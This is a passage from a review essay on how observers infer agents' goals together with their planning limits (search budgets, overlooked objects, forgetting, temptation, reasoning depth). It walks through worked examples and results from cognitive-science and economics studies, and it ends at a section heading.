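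In the click experiments, people tended to look at nearby stops before distant ones, even when an ideal planner would have had no preference. In a later experiment, 93 people planned road trips by looking up hotel prices. The ideal-planner model predicted their searches best when it included a tendency to search forwards from the starting point. Without that tendency, a simple rule of checking the nearest places first predicted them better. Adding the tendency was reasonable because it had already appeared in an earlier experiment, but the researchers still fitted its strength to the new data.

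Pruning raises the same problem. Ignoring whatever follows a large loss may pay off over a lifetime, even if it lost Huys and colleagues' participants money, but their experiment can't test this.

Defenders of the theory can reply that it does make testable predictions as long as the costs stay the same. Suppose the woman thinks about the gate when it is open on one morning in ten, but not when it is open on half of them. No single cost of thinking can explain this, because thinking saves her 0.4 minutes on average in the first case and two minutes in the second. Likewise, costs fitted to a person in one task should predict what that person does in another.

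van Opheusden and colleagues came close to testing this. They fitted their model to 40 people's games against a computer, then used it to predict how the same people would do two other tasks. When participants chose between two moves, the model predicted 58.6% of their choices, compared with 50% for guessing. When they rated their chances of winning from a given position, its predictions correlated with their ratings at 0.38. The researchers had deliberately chosen difficult positions, so these results are better than they look. But all three tasks used the same board game, and the model's settings describe search and attention without putting a cost on either.

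da Silva Castanheira and colleagues made a similar comparison between two sets of mazes. People whose awareness depended more on neighbouring obstacles in one set tended to have more selective awareness in the other, with correlations of 0.48 and 0.42 in strength. This suggests that the way a person simplifies a maze is fairly stable, but again the tasks were nearly identical.

Prystawski and colleagues' theory failed a test of this kind. They included the ten starting situations in which a planner with both limits scored closest to the optimal planner, and expected people to find these easier. The median score was 117.3 in these situations and 116.4 in the others, which is no improvement.

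Another approach is to use an independent measure of the benefit of thinking, which researchers can't adjust to fit the data. In *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (2025), Kuperwajs and colleagues used the chess program Stockfish to estimate how much a deeper search would improve a player's move in positions from about 12.5 million online games. They found that people, especially stronger players, thought for longer when a deeper search would help more. This supports the idea that people think more when thinking helps more, but doesn't show that a person finds thinking equally burdensome in different tasks.

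Two other recent studies suggest that search depth, at least, varies within the same person. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* (2025) used problems that required planning one to eight steps ahead, and found that people's initial plans tended to be only as deep as each problem required. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2026) applied the average amount of search by van Opheusden and colleagues' experienced players, equivalent to looking about five moves ahead, to games that people had never played. It concluded that people reason about new games with a much quicker and shallower simulation. An observer who assumed that a beginner searches as deeply as an experienced player would therefore expect too much of the beginner.

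None of these studies estimated a person's penalty for thinking in one kind of task and used it to predict the same person's behaviour in a very different one. Kuperwajs and colleagues list as open questions whether findings from board games apply to other kinds of planning, and how people should search if their main limit is memory instead of a fixed penalty per computation. An observer can reasonably expect people to neglect branches and overlook obstacles, but can't know in advance how far a particular stranger looks ahead. The observer would have to estimate that from the stranger's own behaviour, much as Banerjee and colleagues estimate simulated drivers' attention from how they drive.

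## Can the goal and the planner's limits be inferred together?

Estimating a stranger's limits from behaviour is difficult because the observer must infer the goal from the same behaviour. A detour by a skilled planner probably leads somewhere the planner wants to go, but the same detour by a poor planner may be very weak evidence about the goal.

### One detour, two explanations

In an example with invented numbers, an agent wants to reach either place A or place B, and the observer considers them equally likely. The agent takes a route that is a detour to A but a reasonable way to B. A skilled planner who wants A takes this route with probability 0.02, and an unskilled one with probability 0.3. If the goal is B, either planner takes it with probability 0.5.

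An observer who knows that the agent is skilled gives A a probability of 0.02 divided by 0.52, or about 4%. If the observer knows that the agent is unskilled, the figure is 0.3 divided by 0.8, or about 38%. If the observer thinks both levels of skill are equally likely, the likelihood of the detour under A is the average of 0.02 and 0.3:

$$P(A \mid \text{detour}) = \frac{0.16}{0.16 + 0.5} \approx 0.24$$

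This is slightly more than the average of the first two answers, because the detour is also evidence about skill. It raises the probability that the agent is unskilled from 50% to 61%. The full result is a probability for each combination of goal and skill:

| | Goal A | Goal B |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 1.5% | 37.9% |
| Unskilled | 22.7% | 37.9% |

If ℓ stands for the agent's limits, the general rule is

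$$P(g, \ell \mid a) \propto P(a \mid g, \ell)\,P(g)\,P(\ell)$$

To get the probability of a goal, the observer adds up the probabilities of all the limits the agent might have.

Watching the agent when its goal is known can help. Suppose the observer once saw the same agent take the detour while going to A on an errand. The agent is then 94% likely to be unskilled, and if it takes the detour again when its goal is unknown, the probability of A is 36%. If it had avoided the detour on the errand, the probability of A would be 21%. The observer learns little from one competent journey, since even an unskilled planner avoids the detour seven times in ten.

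### Temptation and false beliefs

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built an observer that infers what an agent values together with two sources of error, false beliefs (such as thinking that a closed shop is open) and hyperbolic discounting. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward $d$ units of time away counts for $1/(1+kd)$ of its full value. With $k$ at 1 and time in days, $100 today beats $110 tomorrow, which counts for $55. But $110 in 31 days beats $100 in 30 days, so a person who at first prefers the $110 will switch to the $100 when the thirtieth day comes.

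The expected utility of action $a$ in state $s$, seen from a distance of $d$ steps, is

$$EU_{s,d}[a] = \frac{1}{1+kd}\,U(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\big[EU_{s',d+1}[a']\big]$$

Here $U$ is the agent's immediate utility, $s'$ is the next state, and $a'$ is the action the agent expects to take there. A "Naive" agent expects its future self to weigh things as it does now. A "Sophisticated" agent correctly predicts that its future self will be more tempted by whatever is closest.

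Suppose a meal at a café is worth 10 to a woman and a doughnut is worth 4, with $k$ at 1 and time in minutes. The café is five minutes away, and the short route passes a doughnut shop after three. As she sets off, the doughnut counts for 1 and the café for 1.67, so she heads for the café. At the shop door, the doughnut counts for 4 and the café, now two minutes away, for 3.33. If she is Naive, she goes in. If she is Sophisticated, she foresees that she would go in and takes a seven-minute route that avoids the shop, because the café still counts for 1.25 that way.

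The observer infers the utilities $U$, the agent's beliefs $p$, its type $Y$ (Naive, Sophisticated or neither), the discount strength $k$ and the noise β:

$$P(U, p, Y, k, \beta \mid a) \propto P(a \mid U, p, Y, k, \beta)\,P(U)\,P(p)\,P(Y)\,P(k)\,P(\beta)$$

Evans and colleagues gave every quantity a uniform prior within fixed bounds. Their program divided each range into a grid of values and calculated the probability of every combination.

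One test of joint inference gave a program short paths through a small neighbourhood with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut chain. In one path, the agent walks towards the café but turns off into the further doughnut shop, which is inefficient whichever food it prefers. The program infers that the agent is either very noisy or Naive. If it is Naive, it must prefer the café to the doughnuts, but not by enough to resist them.

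In another path, the agent takes a longer route to the café. It may be avoiding temptation, but if the noodle shop on that route is closed, it may instead have wanted noodles and not known about the closure. The two explanations imply different goals, and the program keeps both as possibilities.

A third test used three journeys by one agent, two ending at a doughnut shop and one at the café. The program gave a 59% probability that the agent preferred the café. A version that didn't model temptation inferred that the agent preferred doughnuts and had to treat the café trip as noise.

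### Computation budgets

In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas imagine an agent in a maze that knows what it wants but can't always work out how to get it. When an orange star and a blue star are both easy to find, the agent goes to the orange one. When the path to the orange star is harder to find, but no longer than before, the agent goes to the blue one. The Boltzmann formula can't explain the switch, because the values of the two stars haven't changed. An observer who has seen both journeys can infer that the agent prefers orange and doesn't search very far.

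Their model adds up the predictions for every possible budget:

$$P(a \mid s, i) = \sum_{n} P(n \mid i)\; P(a \mid s, R, n)$$

Here $n$ is the number of computation steps agent $i$ takes before acting, and $R$ is the reward. The program looks for the rewards and the distribution of computation budgets that make the observed actions most probable.

Running a separate search for every budget would take too long, so the method uses anytime algorithms, which can stop at any point and still give an answer. A search that looks 20 moves ahead has already looked one, two and three moves ahead, so one long search gives the predictions for all the shorter ones.

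The researchers tested this on five simulated agents in mazes with five exits, each worth a different amount. The agents had planning budgets of 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 moves ahead, and used a rough formula based on distance and reward to judge the positions they could reach. The observer was given the formula but not the rewards or the budgets. It inferred the budgets almost perfectly and predicted 44% of the agents' next moves, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model. This gap somewhat overstates the new model's advantage, since guessing among four directions would score 25%.

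Jacob and colleagues suggest that the remaining mistakes came entirely from errors in the inferred rewards. If so, the observer inferred how far the agents could see more accurately than where they wanted to go. The paper doesn't report how close the inferred rewards were to the true ones, which would be the direct test of goal inference.

In this model, an agent's distribution of budgets is the same everywhere in the maze. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) lets the depth of planning depend on the situation, so an agent could look further ahead at a junction than in a corridor. According to the paper, earlier work represented depth through the discount rate instead, including a method by Yao and colleagues (2024) that infers a separate rate for each agent and a reward shared by all of them.

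### Overlooked objects

Banerjee and colleagues estimate which objects a driver tends to miss. They assume that the driver forms a construal that leaves out some of the objects on the road, and then plans as if those objects weren't there. The probability of construal $C$ at the start of a journey is

$$P(C \mid s) \propto \exp\Big(\text{VOR}(s, C) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(s, C)\Big)$$

VOR is again the real value of the resulting plan minus the cost of the construal, here one point for each object. Each $\phi_i$ counts the objects of one type, such as ice patches, and the weight $w_i$ is the driver's bias towards noticing them. The observer can't see the construal, so it adds up the probability of the journey under every possible one:

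$$P(\text{journey} \mid w) = \sum_{C} P(C \mid s_1) \prod_t \pi_C(a_t \mid s_t)$$

where $\pi_C$ is the best policy according to the construal. The program then searches for the weights that make this probability highest.

The first test used 1,000 simulated drivers on a small grid, each making five journeys on each of 25 roads. The program recovered their biases about traffic cones and ice well, but was less accurate about parked cars. The rewards help to explain the difference. A driver earns 100 points for reaching the destination, but loses 100 for hitting a parked car, which also ends the journey. If a driver who overlooks a car is certain to hit it, noticing the car is worth about 200 points. The biases ranged only from −50 to 50, so drivers at both extremes would notice the car and steer around it in the same way. A driver who hits a cone loses only 10 points, so a bias can change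 what the driver does.

The researchers also tested whether an observer could explain a limited driver's behavior by inferring an unusual goal. They simulated 100 journeys by a driver who tended to ignore ice, then fitted a model that assumed full attention but allowed the driver to enjoy driving on ice. The model could also adjust the driver's noise and discounting. Even the best-fitting version predicted a much more erratic driver who sometimes failed to arrive. The original driver crossed two ice patches about equally often, but the model's driver crossed the first and mostly avoided the second.

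This is encouraging for joint inference, because a planner's limit can affect behavior in ways that a wrong goal doesn't reproduce. But the researchers chose this road to show that such cases exist, and they tried only a few alternative rewards. They also gave their own program the true reward in every test, and they list inferring rewards and biases together as future work.

A second test used ten scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded traffic. The program estimated the biases of 215 simulated drivers, while the vehicles around them followed the paths of real ones. Each simulated driver paid attention to only one other vehicle at a time. The program needed about 12 minutes of driving, in 80 clips of nine seconds, to recover a driver's biases reliably.

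One approach from economics treats both the goal and the planner's limits as unknown. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of methods for inferring preferences and beliefs, describes agents who choose how much information to gather when gathering it is costly. The observer looks for a reward and an information cost under which the agent's choices would be optimal.

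### Fading memory

*More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) studies an agent that plans well but forgets what it has seen. The agent starts in the corridor of a T-shaped maze. A room at the bottom contains an object, such as a ball, and the agent earns a reward by going to the arm of the T that has the same object. At each step, the agent forgets each stored sighting of the object with probability θ (theta). If θ is 0.4, a single sighting has a 22% chance of lasting three steps.

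The model has a rule for how memory changes and another for how the agent acts on it:

$$P(m_t \mid o_t, m_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, \theta), \qquad P(a_t \mid m_t) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, Q(b_t, a_t)\big)$$

The agent's memory $m_t$ depends on its previous memory, its latest observation $o_t$, its last action and its rate of forgetting. The agent uses this memory to form a belief $b_t$ about where the matching object is, then usually takes the best action given that belief. Because the agent can forget an old sighting, it has to recompute its belief from whatever it still remembers.

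Different rates of forgetting lead to recognisably different behaviour. With perfect memory, the agent looks into the room once and goes straight to the correct arm. At a forgetting rate of 0.4, it looks for longer, and at 0.7 it sometimes forgets on the way and goes back to check. An agent that forgets everything immediately doesn't look and just guesses.

The observer uses a nested particle filter, which has one set of particles inside another. Each outer particle holds a possible value of θ and has its own inner set of particles, each with a possible version of the agent's memory. After each action, the program does the following:

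1. It lets every inner memory fade at the rate its outer particle specifies.
2. It works out what an agent with that memory would believe, and how likely such an agent would be to take the observed action.
3. It gives more weight to the memories that predicted the action, and to the values of θ whose memories did so on the whole.

Suppose the agent sees the ball, walks away and turns back two steps later. The observer is comparing perfect memory with a θ of 0.7. Say that an agent that remembers the ball would turn back with probability 0.02, and one that has forgotten it with probability 0.9. With θ at 0.7, the memory survives two steps 9% of the time, so the likelihood of turning back is

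$$0.09 \times 0.02 + 0.91 \times 0.9 \approx 0.82$$

With perfect memory it is 0.02. If the two were equally likely at first, poor memory is now 98% likely.

In simulations covering 11 values of θ, the observer's average error had fallen by 90% by step 45 and was 0.0087 after 100 steps. Different values of θ could look alike early on, so for an agent with a true θ of 0.4, the observer could not clearly distinguish 0.4 from 0.6 at first. It also took longer to infer θ for noisier agents.

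These results are impressive, but the observer already knew the reward, the maze's layout and how memories fade. Zhu and colleagues call the first tests a proof of concept and accept that their memory model is probably too simple for realistic agents. Inference would be harder if the goal were also unknown. In the example, suppose the agent might instead want to be in the bottom room, and would then turn back with probability 0.9. If all three explanations are equally likely at first, the probability of poor memory falls from 98% to 47%, and the new goal is slightly more likely, at 52%.

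An observer that can choose where to watch the agent may be able to avoid such ties. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) looks for environments that reveal as much as possible about the limits on an agent's planning, but it does not infer the goal.

### Learning the limit first

The errand in the detour example suggests splitting the problem in two. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) first learn an agent's limits from tasks with known goals, then use those limits to infer its goals in new tasks. The limit they study is a mistaken belief about what actions do. For example, a driver who skids on an icy road may have steered correctly for a road with more grip.

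They use the Boltzmann formula, but calculate the value of each action from the agent's beliefs about its effects:

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \hat{T}(\cdot \mid s,a)}\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big]$$

$\hat{T}$ is the probability the agent assigns to each next state $s'$, $V$ is the value of that state, and γ discounts future rewards. In the first stage, the reward $R$ is known and the program searches for the beliefs that make the agent's actions most probable. In the second, it keeps those beliefs fixed and infers $R$.

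The first stage can go wrong if the agent always has the same goal, because any button presses then fit the assumption that the agent believes every button leads straight to the target. Watching the agent pursue several different goals rules this out, because the same beliefs have to account for all its actions. The researchers also tried assuming that the agent expects each action to have an effect that some real action could have. This helped when the agent's beliefs were wrong in the same way everywhere, but not reliably when the errors varied from place to place.

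One test placed a simulated agent on a seven-by-seven grid with scrambled controls, so that pressing "left" might move it down. The agent's actions made sense given its beliefs but often took it the wrong way. The two-stage method learned the agent's rewards accurately, while an observer who assumed that the agent understood the controls learned the wrong ones.

Reddy and colleagues also tested a method that learns rewards and beliefs at the same time. It did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method. They link this result to proofs that observers cannot separate an agent's rationality from its rewards using behaviour alone. In principle, their own program can also learn beliefs when the rewards are unknown, but they found that this usually made the problem too difficult. The two-stage method also had 1,000 demonstrations of each training task, an advantage observers rarely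 get in everyday life.

### What each observer already knows

The observer knows more in advance in some of these studies than in others. The table also includes two tests by Jacob and colleagues that used recordings of people, one with players describing colours to each other and one with people playing chess.

| Study | What the observer infers | What it takes as given | Source of the behaviour |
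|---|---|---|---|
| Evans and colleagues | Utilities, beliefs, discounting and noise | The possible types of error | Short example paths |
| Jacob and colleagues, mazes | Value of each exit, search budgets | How agents search and judge positions | Simulated agents |
| Jacob and colleagues, colours | What descriptions mean, reasoning budgets | The intended colours, during training | People |
| Jacob and colleagues, chess | Search budgets | The goal of winning, and position values learned earlier | People |
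| Banerjee and colleagues | Attention biases | The reward | Simulated drivers |
| Zhu and colleagues | Rate of forgetting, current memory | The reward and how memories fade | Simulated agents |
| Reddy and colleagues, grid | Beliefs about actions, then rewards | Rewards in the training tasks | Simulated agents |

Only the first two rows describe an observer that infers an agent's goals and limits from the same behaviour. In the first, nobody can check the answer, because the paths don't come from an agent with known preferences. In the second, the agents made decisions exactly as the observer assumed. The simulated agents in the other studies also matched the observer's model, apart from the details the observer had to estimate. These tests show that the calculations work when the model is right, but give little evidence about how well an observer does when it is wrong about a person's limits.

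### Tests with people

Evans and colleagues compared their program with human observers. In the first experiment, 120 people saw the agent take either the path that ends at the further doughnut shop or the long route to the café. They knew that the agent was familiar with the area and had seen it choose the café twice before. Of four explanations, they rated giving in to temptation highest for the path to the doughnut shop and avoiding temptation highest for the route to the café.

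In the second experiment, 71 people wrote their own explanations without this background. For both paths, they and the program agreed on the three leading types of explanation and ranked false beliefs and simple preferences above temptation. The program ranked temptation lower because it explains the paths only if the utilities fall within a narrow range. People may have had the same reason, or may have thought of the other explanations first.

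In the third experiment, 50 people saw the agent choose doughnuts twice and the café once. Of these, 54% thought it preferred the café, close to the program's 59%. With so few people, this is hard to distinguish from an even split. The paper gives a margin of error of 7 percentage points, but the usual formula gives about 14. Still, roughly half of the participants thought the agent preferred the option it chose less often. These experiments show that people consider an agent's weaknesses when they judge what it wants, but not that their judgements are correct. Evans and colleagues call for a better standard than human opinion.

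Jacob and colleagues used real behaviour from 948 colour games, with about 47,000 rounds in total. In each round, two players see the same three colours, and one describes a target colour for the other to pick. A speaker might call a purple patch "blue" if another patch is a more typical purple. The budget here is the number of steps of reasoning about what the other player will understand.

When the researchers grouped players by skill, the budget model identified the target 84.0% of the time, compared with 83.9% for a Boltzmann version. When they grouped rounds by difficulty, it scored 82.7%, compared with 83.5% for the Boltzmann version and 83.3% for a model with no such reasoning. So knowing the budget barely helped the observer infer what a speaker meant. The budgets were more informative about how players reasoned. The weakest players seemed to describe colours literally, while stronger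 players sometimes considered how the listener would interpret their descriptions.

In chess, the program first learned the value of positions from about six million moves, then estimated players' planning budgets from about 74,000 others. It correctly predicted 44.2% of moves, slightly more than the 43.8% predicted by a method that adjusts how far players trust their first instinct. The estimated budgets were larger for stronger players, against stronger opponents and in slower games.

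The result for slower games is the most convincing, because extra time lets players search more. The result for stronger players is harder to interpret. The model assumes that everyone judges positions equally well, so its estimates may count better judgement as deeper search. In van Opheusden and colleagues' board game, players improved more through better attention than through deeper planning.

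*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight* describes a similar problem in a route-prediction study by Barnes and colleagues (2024). A model with a ten-step planning horizon predicted routes at least as well as one with an unlimited horizon. That makes the shorter horizon a good choice for prediction, but if both models fit equally well, observers can't tell from the routes how far ahead the travellers were looking.

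Reddy and colleagues asked 12 people to play *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Their program was given each player's target, one of nine landing sites, and estimated what the player believed about the game's physics. People often crashed, and they played as if the game were slower and its gravity weaker than they really were. When the program used these estimates to correct the players' controls, they landed successfully far more often.

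The researchers take this as evidence that the estimates were accurate, since nobody could observe the players' beliefs directly. But the corrections reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, which would also help a player who understood the physics perfectly but reacted too slowly. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge a related possibility, that people may know how a system works but plan with a simpler version of it because the full one is too demanding. The program's estimates could then be a useful description of how the players flew without matching what they believed.

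## Do people assume that others plan well?

Participants in Evans and colleagues' experiments considered temptation and false beliefs when they explained someone's route. But those experiments don't show how well people expect a stranger to plan, or whether they change that expectation as they watch the stranger act.

### Four possible assumptions

Observers might assume any of the following:

- **Near-optimal planning:** Everyone plans well, apart from some random noise in their actions. The maze models work this way. So does a later model by Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, which infers what an agent believes, wants and can see from how it moves.
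- **A generic limited planner:** Everyone has roughly the same limits, as in SIPS with fixed settings.
- **The agent's own limits:** Some agents plan better than others, and observers learn how well each one plans.
- **The observer's own planning:** Other people plan as the observer would.

The earlier detour example, which uses invented numbers, shows how the predictions differ. The agent's route suits place B but is a detour to place A, and an unskilled agent is more likely than a skilled one to take the detour. The table shows the probability an observer should assign to the agent wanting A. In the last column, the observer has already seen the same agent take the detour on an errand to A.

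| Assumption | First sight of the detour | After the errand |
|---|---|---|
| Near-optimal planning | 4% | 4% |
| Generic limited planner | 24% | 24% |
| The agent's own limits | 24% | 36% |
| The observer's own planning | 4% if the observer is skilled, 38% if not | The same |

Researchers have to change what observers know about an agent to distinguish the second assumption from the third, because either could produce the same judgement of an unfamiliar agent. To test the fourth, they have to compare observers who plan differently.

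### An agent's usual way of moving

In *Beyond rationality*, Ongchoco and Jara-Ettinger asked whether people judge an agent's efficiency against the best possible path or against the way that agent normally moves. In their first experiment, people quickly learned an agent's peculiar movements and discounted them when interpreting its actions. In the second, people explained agents' unnecessary movements in their own words. Whether they mentioned a goal depended on how efficient the path was for that agent, not on its absolute efficiency.

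Suppose one man always weaves from side to side as he walks, and another always walks in a straight line. If both swerve towards a shop window, the second man's swerve is better evidence of an interest in the shop. An observer who expected everyone to walk efficiently would draw the same conclusion about both men.

These results suggest that observers don't hold everyone to a single standard, but weaving isn't bad planning. An observer can allow for a habit like this in the same way on every path, while the effect of a planning limit depends on the situation. Someone who looks only two steps ahead will cross an open field easily but go wrong at a pair of locked doors, so to allow for the limit, an observer has to work out which situations are hard for that person.

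### Quick and slow choices

The time someone takes to decide is another clue to what is going on in their mind. Gates, Callaway and colleagues (2021), in *A rational model of people's inferences about others' preferences*, studied what people infer from it. They based their observer on the drift diffusion model, a standard account of simple choices in which a person gathers noisy evidence about two options until one is far enough ahead:

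$$dx = \beta(u_a - u_b)\,dt + \sigma\,dW$$

Here $x$ is the evidence so far for item $a$ over item $b$, $u_a$ and $u_b$ are the values of the two items to the person, β is the person's sensitivity to the difference, and $\sigma\,dW$ is random noise. The person chooses $a$ when $x$ reaches a threshold θ, or $b$ when it reaches −θ. A careful person has a higher threshold.

Ignoring the noise, suppose a careful person needs ten units of evidence before choosing and a careless person needs five. A strong preference supplies two units per second and a weak one supplies one. A careful person with a strong preference and a careless person with a weak one will both choose after five seconds, so an observer has to know how careful the person is to infer the strength of the preference from the time taken.

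In the first experiment, 415 people watched videos of someone choosing between two bowls after 3, 5, 7 or 9 seconds. They rated how strongly the person preferred the chosen item, on a scale where 0 was neutral and 50 was strong. Their ratings fell by 2.9 points for each extra second. In the second experiment, 478 people saw someone choose between items A and B in three seconds, then between A and C in nine. In one condition, the person chose A both times. The slow choice suggests that C is almost as good as A, so C should be better than B. Participants favoured C, with an average rating of 58 on a scale where 50 meant that B and C were equally likely to be chosen next. When the choices alone showed which item the person preferred, the averages were 72 and 75.

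Scimex's *We can guess the choices of others* describes a study in which participants learned someone's social preferences without seeing what the person chose, using only the options and how long each decision took. They predicted best when they also knew the decisions.

Gates and colleagues ran three more experiments to test whether observers adjust for an agent's state of mind. Participants learned that the person choosing was either cautious or careless. According to the model, the speed of the choice should matter more when the person is cautious, because a careless person may choose quickly without a strong preference. The table gives the effects in rating points, with 95% confidence intervals for the last column. The scale ran from 0 to 100 for the videos and from 0 to 50 for the others.

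| Presentation | Participants | Quick rather than slow choice | Cautious rather than careless | Extra effect of speed if cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Videos | 481 | 4.1 | 11.5 | 2.6 (−0.3 to 5.5) |
| Text messages | 480 | 10.5 | 2.5 | 1.6 (0.1 to 3.1) |
| Written descriptions | 481 | 4.8 | 9.0 | 0.8 (−1.4 to 3.0) |

People inferred stronger preferences when the person was cautious, so they didn't treat every agent alike. The evidence that caution changed what participants inferred from a quick choice is much weaker. That effect was statistically significant only with the text messages, where just 25% of participants correctly recognized that the person was described as careless in at least three of four trials. With the written descriptions, 79% did, but the effect was smallest. Participants may have thought that cautious people have stronger preferences and taken speed into account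 separately. But the experiments had little statistical power to detect such a small effect, so they don't rule out that caution changed how participants interpreted speed.

### How much thinking a puzzle needs

Slow decisions can also mean that a problem is hard. In Berke and Jara-Ettinger's *Thinking about thinking through inverse reasoning*, people inferred the mental causes of an agent's pauses as it moved around. In *Thinking about Thinking as Rational Computation*, Berke, Tenenbaum and colleagues then used Rush Hour, a puzzle in which a player slides cars around a crowded grid to let a red car out. Participants saw a puzzle, a pause while a character called Alex solved it mentally, and then the solution. In one experiment, they judged how much of the pause Alex had spent daydreaming, and in the other, how much of the solution Alex had remembered from before.

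The researchers proposed that people expect others to ration their thinking, concentrating on whatever looks most promising. Their model of Alex starts with the red car and makes a subgoal of clearing each car in its way. It usually chooses the options that seem easiest, using two linked estimates of cost:

$$C(b) = \min_{m} C(m), \qquad C(m) = 1 + \sum_{b} C(b) + \mathbb{1}[m \text{ blocks a later move}]$$

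The difficulty of clearing a blockage $b$ is the difficulty of the easiest move that would clear it. The difficulty of a move $m$ is one, plus the difficulty of clearing anything in its way, plus another one if the move would obstruct a later step of the plan. Suppose a truck blocks the red car. The truck can move up freely, which has a difficulty of one, or down after another car has moved, which has a difficulty of two. Clearing the truck therefore has a difficulty of one, and getting the red car out has a difficulty of two. The model usually searches only about one move ahead for these estimates, so an option that looks easy may turn out to be hard.

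Thinking about each move takes 1.8 seconds on average. If a puzzle requires thinking about ten moves, Alex should need about 18 seconds, so a 30-second pause suggests about 12 seconds of daydreaming. The same pause before a harder puzzle may not suggest any daydreaming.

Each experiment had 120 participants and 36 videos. The researchers compared their model with one that searches all possibilities in order, without favouring promising ones, and with a rule based only on the number of moves in the solution. The table gives each one's correlation with people's average judgements.

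| Model | Daydreaming | Remembering |
|---|---|---|
| Selective thinking | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Search in a fixed order | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Number of moves in the solution | 0.67 | 0.23 |

These results fit a generic limited planner better than one that finds the answer without time or effort. People seem to expect others to take time to think and to think selectively. But Alex always ended with the shortest solution, so participants had no mistakes to interpret. Someone can expect others to limit how much they think and still be surprised when they fail. The experiments are also weak evidence of how people would judge a stranger's speed, because participants first watched two videos that showed how fast Alex normally worked.

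### The observer's own speed

Many of these participants reported solving the puzzles themselves. If they used their own speed as the standard, fast solvers would expect Alex to be fast too, and would attribute a long pause to daydreaming. Berke, Sterling and colleagues tested this with 300 people in *No signatures of first-person biases in Theory of Mind judgments about thinking*. Each person judged Alex's daydreaming in six videos, then solved six other puzzles while being timed. Under this hypothesis, people who took longer on their own puzzles should have attributed less daydreaming to Alex, giving a negative correlation.

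The researchers found no such correlation. In the simplest analysis, of 202 people who had all solved the four easiest puzzles, it was 0.02 (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 0.16). When they adjusted for the difficulty of each puzzle, they could include 282 people, and the correlation was 0.04 (−0.08 to 0.16). They also used each person's speed to predict that person's rating of each video. The predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.06, but the correlation was about the same when the researchers shuffled the predictions among the participants.

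All but six of the 300 said they had tried to solve the puzzles in their heads. *People Reconstruct Others' Cognitive Processes by Representing Their Minds as Computational Systems* reports six experiments that could reconcile this with the missing correlation. It found that people use their own thinking to estimate how much computation a problem needs, but still judge other people's thinking without bias. On this account, people use their own experience to judge how hard a puzzle is, but not how fast someone else solves it.

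Speed may be unusually easy to correct for, since the observer only has to scale a time up or down. Berke and colleagues point out that it is harder to correct for one's own silly mistakes or lucky first guesses, and that beginners may have no idea what strategies experts use. The videos also showed the solution, which participants could have used to judge the difficulty. An observer who has overlooked a shortcut has no such help and can't correct for an error they don't know about.

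### How far opponents think ahead

In economics experiments, players often have to predict how much reasoning their opponents will do. *Beliefs and endogenous cognitive levels* (Agranov, Potamites and colleagues, 2012) used a game in which everyone in a group of eight chooses a number from 0 to 100. Whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the group's average wins.

Level-k theory sorts players by how many steps of reasoning they seem to take. A level-0 player chooses at random, averaging 50. A level-1 player expects this and chooses about 33, and a level-2 player expects 33 and chooses about 22. If everyone kept reasoning this way and expected the others to do the same, they would all choose 0.

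The researchers gave different groups of undergraduates different opponents: other undergraduates, economics graduate students with training in such games, or computers that chose at random. Against seven computers, the best choice $x$ has to allow for its own effect on the average:

$$x = \frac{2}{3} \times \frac{7 \times 50 + x}{8}, \qquad \text{so } x \approx 31.8$$

Anyone capable of at least one step of reasoning should therefore look like a level-1 player against the computers, even if they can do more steps. The table leaves out level-0 players and those whose choices didn't fit any level.

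| Opponents | Students | Mean choice | Level 1 | Higher levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates | 91 | 35.1 | 25% | 26% |
| Graduate students | 99 | 28.6 | 20% | 35% |
| Computers | 85 | 34.3 | 49% | None |

No undergraduate chose a number below 1 against other undergraduates, but 10% did against the graduate students. Some students could evidently follow the reasoning to the end, but those facing other undergraduates didn't act as if their opponents would. This counts against the view that people assume others plan near-optimally, and against the view that they assume everyone plans in the same way.

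Another 54 students chose a number for every mixture of computers and graduate students. A little more than half seemed to choose at random and showed no sign of adjusting to their opponents. The rest generally chose lower numbers as graduate students replaced computers, so the same person may reason more or less deeply depending on the opponent.

Alaoui and Penta (2014), in *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning*, separate what players can work out for themselves from what they believe about their opponents. In their game, two players each name a number from 11 to 20 and receive that many tokens. A player who names exactly one less than the opponent gets 20 extra tokens, and if the players tie, each gets 10 extra. The obvious choice is 20, the best reply to that is 19, the best reply to 19 is 18, and so on.

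Suppose player $i$ can manage $\hat{k}_i$ steps of this reasoning. In the model, the number of steps $i$ can attribute to opponent $j$ is

$$\hat{k}^{\,i}_{j} = \min\{\hat{k}_i - 1,\; K^{\,i}_{j}\}$$

where $K^{\,i}_{j}$ is the number the opponent would manage given the ability $i$ credits them with and the rewards at stake. A player who can take three steps and faces an opponent believed to take one will expect 19 and name 18. Against a supposed expert, the same player can imagine only two steps, so expects 18 and names 17. The player's own ability limits what the player can attribute to others, but isn't a model of how everyone thinks.

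Alaoui and Penta tested the theory on 120 undergraduates in Barcelona. They divided the students by degree subject or by test score, and used these labels to change what the students believed about their opponents. As the theory predicted, students reasoned further when they believed their opponents were more sophisticated and when the reward for reasoning correctly was higher. The labels had a larger effect when the rewards were lower.

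The evidence that people expect different amounts of reasoning from different opponents is clearer in these games than in the puzzles. But the researchers told the players who their opponents were, and everyone knew the goal. Someone watching a stranger has to infer both the stranger's ability and their goal from a few actions, and may rely much less on beliefs about ability.

### Observers who overlook plans

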